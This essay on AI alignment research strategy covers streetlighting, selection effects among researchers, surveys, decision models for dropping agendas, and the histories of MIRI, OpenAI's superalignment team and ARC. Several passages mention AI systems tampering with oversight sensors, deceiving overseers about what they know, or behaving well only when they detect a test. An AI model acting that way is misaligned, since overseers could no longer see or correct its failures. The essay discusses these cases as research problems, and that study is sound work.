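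Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. It passes the second step easily, since every assistant might obey its user while people as a whole lost influence, but the third step is difficult because there is only one world economy to observe. Researchers could compare countries or industries that automate at different speeds, and check whether governments respond less to citizens as those governments depend less on citizens' work. This would test part of the argument, but it would miss the effect of anything that reaches every country at once, such as a new model released worldwide. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the same countries before and after the change.

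## Correcting for which problems researchers find easy to work on

Measuring how automation changes the way governments treat their citizens could take decades, whereas a researcher can test a chatbot in an afternoon. Someone who needs results before a grant runs out will probably test the chatbot. If enough researchers choose this way, most of a field can end up working on a problem that few of its members would have picked as the most important.

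Critics use the term "streetlighting" for working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, rather than because solving it matters most. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Streetlighting weakens a natural argument for any popular agenda, which is that so many capable people can't all be working on the wrong problem.

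### How a consensus can form by itself

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) mostly takes for granted that streetlighting has taken over alignment research and tries to explain how it happened.

His main explanation is selection. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check it. She learns why this is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge their answers. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it helps.

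A model with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 researchers start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. Each year, 80 percent of those on the easy problem stay in the field, compared with 40 percent of those on the hard one.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 40 | 20 | 67% |
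| After two years | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| After three years | 25.6 | 3.2 | 89% |

After three years, about 89 percent of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem, though nobody judged it more important. Even if 75 of the 100 had started on the hard problem because they thought it mattered more, 73 percent of those remaining would be working on the easy one.

New researchers reduce the effect if they divide evenly between the problems. If 100 join every year, the easy problem's share settles at 75 percent. But new researchers need supervisors, and if the newcomers divide in the same proportions as the people already there, the share keeps rising.

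In this model, the easy problem would become just as popular if it were worthless, so its popularity is not evidence that it is important. In real fields, researchers and funders do consider importance, so a consensus is some evidence. Judging how strong that evidence is requires estimating how many people would work on the problem even if it were unimportant.

Researchers who agree on a problem may also have learned about it from the same few sources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophical concerns of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into five technical problems. Fifty researchers who took their problem from that paper have not made fifty independent judgements.

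Wentworth accepts that the easy problem might still be the right one.

### Turning away from the hard part

Newcomers seem to drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to leave, so selection can't explain the drift. Wentworth's explanation is that they flinch away from the hard problems. A third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People then couldn't see what had gone wrong, so they couldn't correct it and try again. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

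Carol might later justify her choice of problem by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that an easier version is still useful, or that she only wants to make near-term AI safe enough to solve the rest. According to Wentworth, though, she most often doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

This explanation is hard to refute. Wentworth says that someone who loses one of these excuses will promptly find another, but a researcher with a good reason would say much the same things as Carol. A more informative test would be whether Carol wrote down her simplifying assumption when she made it, and whether she has ever checked since then if she could remove it.

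Wentworth also thinks companies favour convenient accounts of risk. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and needs a safety strategy. One expert thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another's view can be stretched to allow racing. The executive adopts the second expert's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more permissive of racing than what the expert believes. This would happen whether the executive was cynical or sincerely worried.

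The essay's company is invented, but even a reader who rated the essay negatively agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. The safety teams, who are best placed to object, are also small. Arb Research estimates that they make up under 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies.

Selection among those staff can also work in the other direction. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* warns against citing surveys of long-term safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind without mentioning who chooses such jobs. People who think AI is harmless rarely apply, and those who think the companies shouldn't exist may not apply either. These surveys can therefore miss both ends of the range of views on AI risk.

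### Plans that miss the hard part

In 2022 Soares made a related criticism of the field's plans. He expects that an AI system will at some point become far more capable in many new areas at once, and that whatever made it behave well won't carry over to the same extent. He calls this the sharp left turn. He took each plan in turn, assumed it would succeed, and asked whether that would help with this problem.

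One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system capable enough to plot aimed at any chosen goal, even making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easier to define than truthfulness, which depends on what listeners will believe and what a speaker can fairly leave out. Researchers would therefore have to solve the hard part, keeping such a system aimed at a chosen goal, before the plan could begin.

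Another plan was to train a second system alongside the first to reveal what the first one knows. Soares thought this assumed that the first system would gain its abilities mainly through training. Humans gained many of theirs from culture rather than genes, and an AI system that improved in a similar way might start using concepts that the second system couldn't interpret.

By his rough count, about three approaches attacked part of the hard problem, and one or two more might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. About two others might make AI slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem too hard to solve.

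The count depends on the sharp left turn. If abilities and good behaviour improve together during training, several of the nine plans aren't avoiding anything. Soares also says he doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn. If so, his doubters can't name evidence that would settle the matter in time. He also admits that most of the plans he answers are his own imagined versions and that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

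One exchange in the essay, which uses real quotations, concerns Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's work on image classifiers that learn from faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always agree. When the program is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, it should detect that either feature could explain the labels and ask which one people meant. Soares thought this was a fine simple tool but couldn't see how it would help anyone aim a vastly more capable system. Armstrong replied that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had run their course, at least for now, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. Unlike Carol, he had not flinched from the hard problem, but he and Soares disagreed about whether working on the easy problem leads to progress on the hard one.

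### Replies to the charge

A reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what it calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Suppose solving a hard problem would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and solving an easy one would cut it by 1 point. If one more researcher raises the chance of solving the hard problem by 0.01 percentage points and the easy one by 1 point, the expected reductions in risk are

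$$20 \times 0.0001 = 0.002 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

so the researcher does five times as much good on the easy problem. But if solving the easy problem wouldn't reduce the risk at all, its tractability is worth nothing. The drunk man's mistake is to search where he knows the keys can't be. If there were some chance that he had dropped them near the streetlight, and he could see nothing in the park, he would be right to start there.

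Wentworth's critics also say he expects too much of a field. The researcher Leo Gao pointed out that most work in any field is bad, often predictably and partly because of incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed, but replied that in alignment the *most popular* work is bad. Defenders of the field answered that this was also true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how language models improve with size. These examples support Wentworth's view that popularity is a poor guide to importance, but they also show that a field can progress quickly while most of its members work on other things.

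After 1969, neural-network researchers faced the same charge that alignment researchers face now. Well into the era of large language models, some language experts still insisted that the networks were only matching patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. They were partly right about the networks' weaknesses but wrong that there had been no progress. Wentworth answered that people can often tell when work won't lead to the hard problem, by asking whether it would still matter once someone had solved everything else. He allowed that interpretability might pass this test if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

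The comparison with neural networks has a weakness, though. Someone who builds a larger network soon finds out whether it performs better, but someone who makes today's chatbots more honest may not find out whether the method works on a much more capable system until people are relying on that system.

Another reviewer liked the essay but questioned whether alignment research has to aim at one big problem. This reviewer argued that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, and that the field might do better to seek a deep scientific understanding. One researcher behind the truthfulness plan replied similarly to Soares, saying that the plan was never meant to solve the hard part, which the researcher couldn't see clearly enough to attack. Trying too early would probably produce work that missed the point, so it seemed better to build up nearby knowledge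 and check now and then whether the central problem had become clearer.

This is the most convincing reply because it includes a way to notice that the plan isn't working. But it would be easy for a researcher to state the plan and never follow it. One who takes it seriously could schedule a date to return to the central problem and write down beforehand what should be clearer by then.

### Theorists choose what they enjoy too

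Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc can see how to start on the hard problems, and that the field has mostly recruited students who can't. But people who enjoy abstract mathematics will also find some problems more inviting than others. One reader thought the essay was mostly someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that other researchers have different tastes.

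Theorists usually show progress by proving things, and convenient assumptions can make a proof much easier. One commenter on Soares's essay described an agent that, given a suitable setting, provably wouldn't try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers already include a true description of the world, and the agent currently needs far too much computation to run. The commenter considers these ordinary computer science problems that others can work on, and may be right. Bob could make the same claim about the gaps in his work on debate.

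Soares's count has a selection effect of its own. MIRI, where he worked, had funded or offered to fund nearly everyone whose new work he thought would help with the hard problem. He acknowledges that this is no coincidence, but it means his count and MIRI's choice of grants largely reflect the same opinion.

Others think the field has had too much theory. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude hacks and intuition, and expects the same of alignment. People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) often criticised the AI safety movement for relying too much on theoretical arguments, being insular and lacking independent thought. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, but their complaint about theory is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's.

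Wentworth wants physicists who join the field to form a mostly separate community. This might protect people like Alice from the pressure to show quick results. It would also separate theorists from the people most likely to tell them their assumptions don't fit any real system.

### Whether alignment is "pre-paradigmatic"

Many people in the field call alignment pre-paradigmatic, a term taken from Kuhn. They mean that researchers don't yet share a framework for deciding which problems to solve and what counts as a solution. If they are right, researchers shouldn't expect a consensus yet, and should be suspicious of one that forms quickly.

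*Disagreements about alignment* questions the phrase because it suggests that a clear paradigm will eventually arrive. The essay instead recommends that researchers work on their disagreements deliberately, by stating each framework's assumptions and inviting people to attack them.

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers, inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. It took its central ideas from there, such as that networks represent things and spread each representation over many neurons. It also took its methods, such as finding what makes a neuron most active or disabling part of the network to see what changes. Sharkey thinks the field is in a crisis, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the thing that sparse autoencoders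 are supposed to find. He thinks Smith and colleagues' disappointing results on harmful prompts finally brought the crisis on.

The label affects what researchers should do next. People in a young field might reasonably wait for a framework to emerge, while people in a crisis should question the one they have. Sharkey's history also shows where a streetlight can come from. Interpretability researchers could start quickly because neuroscientists had already developed the tools, although he notes that those tools haven't led to a huge amount of progress on brains. (His suggested replacement is a method that his own team develops. He says it isn't yet robust enough to show that it solves the problems in practice, so it needs testing by people with no stake in it.)

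*Methodological disaster zone* compares interpretability with post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training researchers also published contradictory results and found that contaminated data explained some supposed breakthroughs, but they never declared a crisis and continued to make progress.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" can also be convenient. Someone who considers every existing framework hopeless has an excuse not to read other researchers' work, and if funders like to support pre-paradigmatic research, their grantees have a reason never to settle on a paradigm. Kuhn thought that paradigms win support by solving problems that people in the field already consider pressing. So it may be more useful to drop the label and ask an agenda's rivals whether it has solved anything they consider important.

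### What researchers believe about their own field

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports the answers about 125 alignment researchers gave in 2024. Respondents generally thought the field was not on track to solve alignment and that its agendas didn't cover the plausible approaches well. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and much less excited about theory.

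Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. The survey didn't test this, and their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches, so they have an interest in the explanation. Respondents may also have thought evaluations were the best option in a field that was doing badly overall. Only about 40 percent had been involved in the field for two years or more. This would fit Wentworth's account of people leaving, but fast growth alone could also explain it.

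The respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they wrongly believed that most colleagues expected human-level AI within five years. So a consensus that everyone talks about may not exist.

A more useful survey for detecting streetlighting, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), asked 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 technical areas separately, and 53 responded. An area counted as important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable, including eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up.

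The overall ranking hides this because it multiplies the two scores. An area that gets 5 out of 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, so it ranks below one that gets 3.5 for both and scores 12.25. O'Brien and colleagues list the eight areas separately for this reason, and suggest these areas need larger, multi-year programmes. Alice might have stayed if her grant had lasted five years instead of a few months.

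The samples were tiny, though, and the top-ranked area's perfect score for importance came from three people. The researchers also invited mainly authors of important papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew, so many ratings probably came from people who had already chosen to work in the areas they rated.

CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In 2026 the group polled a panel of 14 researchers and collected 1,444 votes from a wider community, about 96 on each of 15 questions. One question asked whether extra work on s-risks, the danger of suffering on a vast scale, was more important than extra work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards yes, but most of its members already focused on s-risks, and the wider community leaned towards no. Both groups leaned against the claim that s-risk research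 was on track, with only 3 of 73 community respondents agreeing. One respondent said this was hard to judge without clear feedback. A lack of clear feedback is also the condition under which selection for easy problems would drive researchers away.

### Checks an agenda can run

The first check is to name the person who would report that researchers had chosen the wrong problem. At the bank, the engineers who build the lie-detecting probe are unlikely to notice that customers are misled by omission, but the staff who handle complaints might. If those staff cannot reach the engineers, the bank has nobody in this role.

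The team should then work out what that person would lose by making the report. An engineer who says the probe is aimed at the wrong problem may lose a project, a promotion and some friends. A funder could reduce these losses by promising another year's pay to anyone who closes their own project and explains why in writing. The field would then have a written account of Alice's few months of work. Without one, it has only Bob's results, even though Alice learned more about the hard problem than most people.

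Teams should also talk to people who have left. In the model, about 71 of the original 100 researchers leave within three years, including 47 who had worked on the hard problem. A survey of those who remain would miss them all. Some will have left because they couldn't solve the hard problem, and others because they decided it didn't matter. A team needs to know which reason each person had.

Outsiders can help if they first understand the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many were unfamiliar with basic safety concepts, especially those least concerned about AI risk. An outsider's first objection may therefore be a misunderstanding. A team could ask the outsider to restate the team's problem until both agree on the wording, before asking what is wrong with it. The team should choose someone who sincerely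 disagrees, since sincere dissent was more effective than assigned dissent in Nemeth's experiments. It should also pay the same fee whatever the answer.

Such checks seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, nine of which seriously discussed their own limitations. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person judged all the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Still, the contrast makes sense, since an author can easily add a paragraph on limitations, whereas an outside audit might overturn the result.

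The first team to invite auditors may also look worse than rivals that don't, even if its work is better. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and proposes a common code that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to everyone. The code would make it easier to catch false results, but an auditor could confirm every result and still miss that the team is solving the wrong problem. Kimball's engineer found no error in his arithmetic, and an auditor wouldn't have found one either. The auditor also needs to see the written problem and the aim, and be allowed to say that they don't match.

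## Deciding whether to persist, reformulate or stop

If an auditor tells the bank's engineers that their problem doesn't match their aim, the engineers can repair the probe, reformulate the problem, test whether the auditor is right, or stop.

Repair makes sense if the researchers can trace the trouble to a particular fault, such as bad labels, and a perfect probe would still protect customers. It usually takes the least effort. But they can always find something else to repair, so they should decide beforehand how many more attempts to make.

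The engineers need a specific alternative before they reformulate. If complaints show that customers make mistakes because the chatbot leaves out information, the engineers can work on detecting those omissions, and much of their data and skill will still be useful. They should keep the original aim fixed, or they may choose a new problem just because their existing probe solves it.

Running a test is best when researchers don't know whether to persist, reformulate or stop, and the result would change what they do. Showing hand-corrected conversations to new customers was such a test. Researchers can also choose a signpost in advance to help them decide when to run the test.

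The researchers can also stop without proving that the formulation is wrong. The bank might be about to replace the chatbot, or simpler fees might help customers more. But they should record why they stopped. Otherwise, the next team may avoid a good problem or return to a bad one.

### When a test is worth its cost

An illustrative calculation shows when to test. Suppose the engineers have 20 researcher-years of work left and a test would take one. The test detects a wrong formulation 80 percent of the time and mistakenly rejects a sound one 10 percent of the time. Finishing the work is worth nothing if the formulation is wrong and 40 researcher-years if it is sound, so dropping a sound formulation loses a net 20 researcher-years.

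If *p* is the probability that the formulation is wrong, the average gain from testing first, compared with simply carrying on, is

$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 20p}_{\text{wasted work avoided}} - \underbrace{0.1 \times 20(1-p)}_{\text{sound work lost}} - \underbrace{1}_{\text{the test}} = 18p - 3$$

Testing is therefore worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds one in six. If the chance is 0.3, testing gains 2.4 researcher-years. The engineers could also stop immediately, which would neither gain nor lose anything.

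| Chance that the formulation is wrong | Carry on | Test, and stop if it gives an alarm | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **16** | 14.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8 | **10.4** | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| 0.8 | −12 | −0.6 | **0** |

Running the test is the best choice when the probability that the agenda is solving the wrong problem is between about 0.17 and 0.77. At 0.1, the test is not worth running, because even an alarm would raise that probability only to 0.47, and continuing would still be slightly better than stopping.

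Whether to test an agenda depends heavily on how much would be lost by dropping a sound one. If that loss were 100 researcher-years instead of 20, testing would be worthwhile only if the chance that the agenda was solving the wrong problem exceeded 42 percent. People who think their agenda might prevent a catastrophe should therefore worry more about false alarms, and could repeat the test before acting on one.

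The calculation also doesn't account for how long the work takes. Twenty researcher-years could mean four people for five years or 20 people for one. In the second case, a test that takes one person a year would finish too late to save any researcher time.

### Four reasons for changing an agenda

Researchers may change an agenda because its formulation proved mistaken, the problem proved too hard, time ran short, or funding and fashion changed. Only a mistaken formulation means the agenda was solving the wrong problem, but the announcement of new priorities can look the same in all four cases.

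Two questions help to separate them. Would the researchers use a complete solution if someone handed it to them tomorrow? If it wouldn't serve their aim, they have rejected the formulation. If they would use it, would they resume the work given another fifty years and plenty of money? If so, they have rejected only its prospects. (Someone who answers no to the second question probably thinks the problem is too hard for anyone like them.)

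The distinction matters to outsiders because a mistaken formulation is a problem for everyone who shares it, while a lack of time matters only to people who expect the same deadline.

OpenAI's superalignment agenda ended for organisational reasons. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to solve alignment in four years, and disbanded it the following year after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune (2024) also quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If Leike was right, the team's end is very weak evidence about whether it had chosen the right problem.

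### MIRI, from mathematics to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI (2024), they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Building such AI sooner, however well the founders did it, would no longer have served their aim of a good future.

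From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, a mathematical theory of agents. A chess program can treat itself as separate from the board, but an AI system acting in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to reason about itself. It is also smaller than its surroundings and may have parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted mathematics that could describe such a system.

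Soares (2018) says in *2018 Update* that the purpose of the results was "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, while a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. The results weren't supposed to tell anyone how to build a safe AI system, and Soares admitted that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely.

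It is hard to show that an agenda has the wrong formulation when its purpose is to find the right one. Such an agenda needs some other sign of progress. Soares acknowledged that evidence of MIRI's progress had to come mostly from abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations.

In 2017 MIRI added a new line of research, in which engineers built software to test the theorists' intuitions. They hoped to replace gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network's weights, with something people could understand from the start. Soares said the new work approached the same sort of problem from new angles. He gave mostly practical reasons for it: ordinary good engineers could now contribute, MIRI had more money, and AI was advancing quickly. MIRI kept most of this work secret by default, so outsiders couldn't check it.

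Three years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the new research had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. He stopped anyway, because the work was going too slowly to finish before he expected advanced AI to arrive. Some staff stayed to try to rescue it, though MIRI pointed out that this took time away from looking for a better plan.

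Soares's decision was reasonable if he was right about the deadline, since he didn't need a diagnosis to see that the work was too slow. But with no diagnosis and few published details, other teams couldn't tell whether to try the same theory with better engineers or avoid it. An employee commenting on Vermeer (2025), *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still considered a research push from around 2020 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. That may be true, since a good decision can still fail, but people who had pursued a flawed theory might well say the same.

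In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had more hope for governments, because policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously since ChatGPT than MIRI expected. In a poll the previous autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until human-level AI. One researcher expected it to take 52 years, and so would have had much less reason to give up on slow mathematical research.

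One colleague, Lisa, disagreed with the change. She argued in the notes to the announcement that research was still what MIRI did best, and that it should shift towards evidence and standards that regulators could use.

The Agent Foundations team left that June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more doubtful that the work would produce significant results soon enough. It also praised the team and called its work a real attempt at one of the most important challenges people face, which suggests that MIRI did not think the team was working on the wrong problem.

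By 2026 MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a daily news service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, hoping readers will then consider the risk of extinction. Members of its governance team drafted a treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI was still doing a small amount of technical alignment research in late 2025.

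MIRI wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, so it hasn't concluded that alignment is the wrong problem. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in a statement to a US Senate forum that he hoped alignment was solvable in principle, given a large effort that might take generations.

A shortage of time doesn't fully explain the change. A halt would provide time, so an organisation that campaigns for one has an extra reason to keep slow research going, as commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out. One argued that people should maximise the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights, since a delay with no useful research achieves nothing. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations in particular.

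Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. They seem to consider the problem too hard as well as too urgent.

### ARC, from hidden knowledge to estimating behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up. Suppose a model reports that a vault is secure. It may be reporting its own information about the vault, or it may be predicting what a person watching the screen would believe, despite having detected that someone covered the camera with a picture. ARC wanted a way to train models to do the first.

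The next step was to look for the reason behind a model's output. If researchers could explain why a model normally reports that the vault is secure, they might notice when it produced the same report in an unusual way. ARC argued that finding explanations would be a well-posed search problem once "explanation" had a formal definition. It also argued that if explanations proved too hard to find, that would be an important obstacle for interpretability in general.

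ARC wanted these explanations to be heuristic arguments, which don't have to be proofs. They give a reasonable estimate by assuming, for example, that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. A personal account by an ARC researcher, published by ARC, illustrates this with the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and 520 qualify. An estimate based on sampling would be 52 percent. A heuristic estimate starts at 50 percent, because nothing seems to favour even over odd, and hardly changes, because the 1,000 results give no information about the other billion.

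Sampling works better if the numbers have an unknown pattern. But it assumes that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, which is dangerous with a model that may behave well only when it detects a test. ARC hopes to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so.

In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of beating random sampling at predicting what a neural network will output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. ARC has since found a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, averaged over many such networks, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods.

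Real models are harder because training gives their weights a structure that random weights lack. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure, and calls continued failure a "huge red flag". That would be a good test of the agenda if it had a deadline. Work on noticing unusual reasons for an output is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

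ARC has therefore moved some way from its original question, what a model knows, towards how often a model will do something terrible, though it has never said that the original question was mistaken. A critic could say ARC chose the new goal because it is much easier to tell whether a method beats sampling than whether a model is being honest. ARC's best answer would be to succeed on trained networks with realistic inputs, because success on random networks alone wouldn't make anyone safer.

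ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned to lead it in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

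These bets would fail in different ways. If some dangerous behaviour had no explanation, ARC would have formulated its problem wrongly, because asking what explains the behaviour presupposes that something does. If explanations exist but take too long to find, the formulation could still be sound. ARC has named growing pessimism about tractability as one reason it would change direction, which is a judgement about the agenda's prospects rather than its formulation.

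### Which changes reject a formulation

| Change | Stated reason | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI stops trying to speed up AI, about 2003 | Greater intelligence doesn't ensure greater morality | The formulation |
| MIRI adds engineering research, 2017 | More people could contribute, and haste seemed essential | Nothing; it adds a method |
| MIRI scales that research back, 2020 | Progress was too slow, for unknown reasons | Its prospects, and possibly the theory |
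| MIRI turns to policy, announced 2024 | Technical work would probably come too late, and governments seemed more receptive | The prospects of technical work |
| OpenAI disbands its superalignment team, 2024 | Its leaders left, one of them complaining about resources and priorities | Neither |
| ARC sets out to beat sampling, 2025 | The goal is more concrete and more useful | Its earlier tests of success |
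| ARC sets aside the search for unusual reasons, by 2026 | Nobody could state it precisely | Its near-term prospects |

Researchers clearly rejected a formulation only in the first change. Google DeepMind's team had mixed reasons for turning to pragmatic interpretability. They gave up reconstruction error because they considered it a poor measure, but they gave up full reverse-engineering partly because it seemed too far off.

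This classification relies on what organisations say about themselves, and it is easier for them to say they ran out of time than to say they were wrong. People also sometimes change their minds without saying why. A commenter on Vermeer's post, drawing on a review by Clara Collier, complained that Yudkowsky had never explained why he stopped expecting advanced AI to come from symbolic programs and began expecting it from deep learning. That assumption could affect which mathematics of agents is worth doing, so changing it might amount to reformulating the problem without saying so.

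### Why a field might keep what a person would drop

A researcher who sensibly leaves an agenda with poor prospects may still make the field worse off. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained that if every scientist joins the approach most likely to succeed, nobody is left to try the alternative, even though that approach may already have more people than it can use.

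An invented example shows the size of the effect. Twenty researchers choose between two approaches. With *n* people on the favourite and *m* on the alternative, the chances of success are

$$0.6 \times \frac{n}{n+2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times \frac{m}{m+2}$$

so each extra person helps less than the one before. If all 20 join the favourite, the field has a 55 percent chance of success. If 14 join the favourite and six the alternative, the chances are 52.5 and 22.5 percent. Provided the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 63 percent.

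Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce this division. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the successful group wins a prize. If the groups have 14 and six members, each person has a 3.75 percent chance of winning (ignoring the case where both groups succeed), so nobody gains by switching. The best possible split, 13 and seven, is hardly better for the field.

This requires researchers to know roughly how each approach's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, and to recognise success when it happens. Alignment researchers may be unable to recognise it, and ambition may then lead them to streetlighting instead. The approaches also have to differ in the right way. For example, two methods of building the bank's probe would offer no protection if customers were mostly misled by omission.

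In Kevin Zollman's models, published in 2007 and 2010, scientists also learn from results. Each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, observes how often it works, and shares the results with colleagues. A few unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and because nobody tries it again, nobody discovers the mistake.

Suppose a new method works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. In ten trials, the new method has a 26 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If every scientist sees those ten trials, they may all abandon the new method, but if each hears from only a few colleagues, some will keep using it long enough to get better evidence. Zollman found that poorly connected groups were slower but more often reached the right answer. Groups whose members started with stubborn opinions benefited similarly, but groups that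 were both stubborn and poorly connected could stay divided for too long. The diversity of methods has to be temporary, because the goal is for everyone to end up using the better one.

Later studies narrowed the result. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult because there are few scientists, samples are small and the methods differ little. In the example, 1,000 trials would cut the chance of a misleading result to less than one in 1,000. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the details of the model.

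Learning seems difficult in alignment, since few people work on most of its agendas and their evidence is weak. But the evidence may also be misleading in a way that Zollman's models leave out. In those models, more trials eventually reveal the better method. If an AI system can detect a certain kind of test, running more of those tests won't reveal the better method, however researchers share the results. Zollman's models are also a poor justification for secrecy, because isolated groups help only if others eventually hear what they found. MIRI's unpublished research kept an alternative going for a few years, but it left other researchers with little to learn from.

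### Few people and short deadlines

Spreading researchers out does more harm when an approach needs a minimum number of people. Suppose six researchers working together have a 30 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, but three have only a 5 percent chance. If the six split into two independent teams of three, the chance that at least one team finishes is just under 10 percent. The small teams might catch up with a longer deadline, so a field that expects advanced AI within a few years has a reason to concentrate its people.

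The reason is weaker if the popular approaches are likely to fail together. Christiano thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that the failures would be highly correlated. If the chance of a breakdown is 25 percent and a backup would work in a tenth of those cases, there is a 2.5 percent chance that the backup works when the existing methods fail, compared with no chance for another popular method with the same weakness.

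Staffing the backup means moving people from other work, which is a mistake if it lowers the chance that the main approaches succeed by more than 2.5 percentage points. Iterative alignment has hundreds of staff and could probably spare ten, but a field of 20 people might not be able to.

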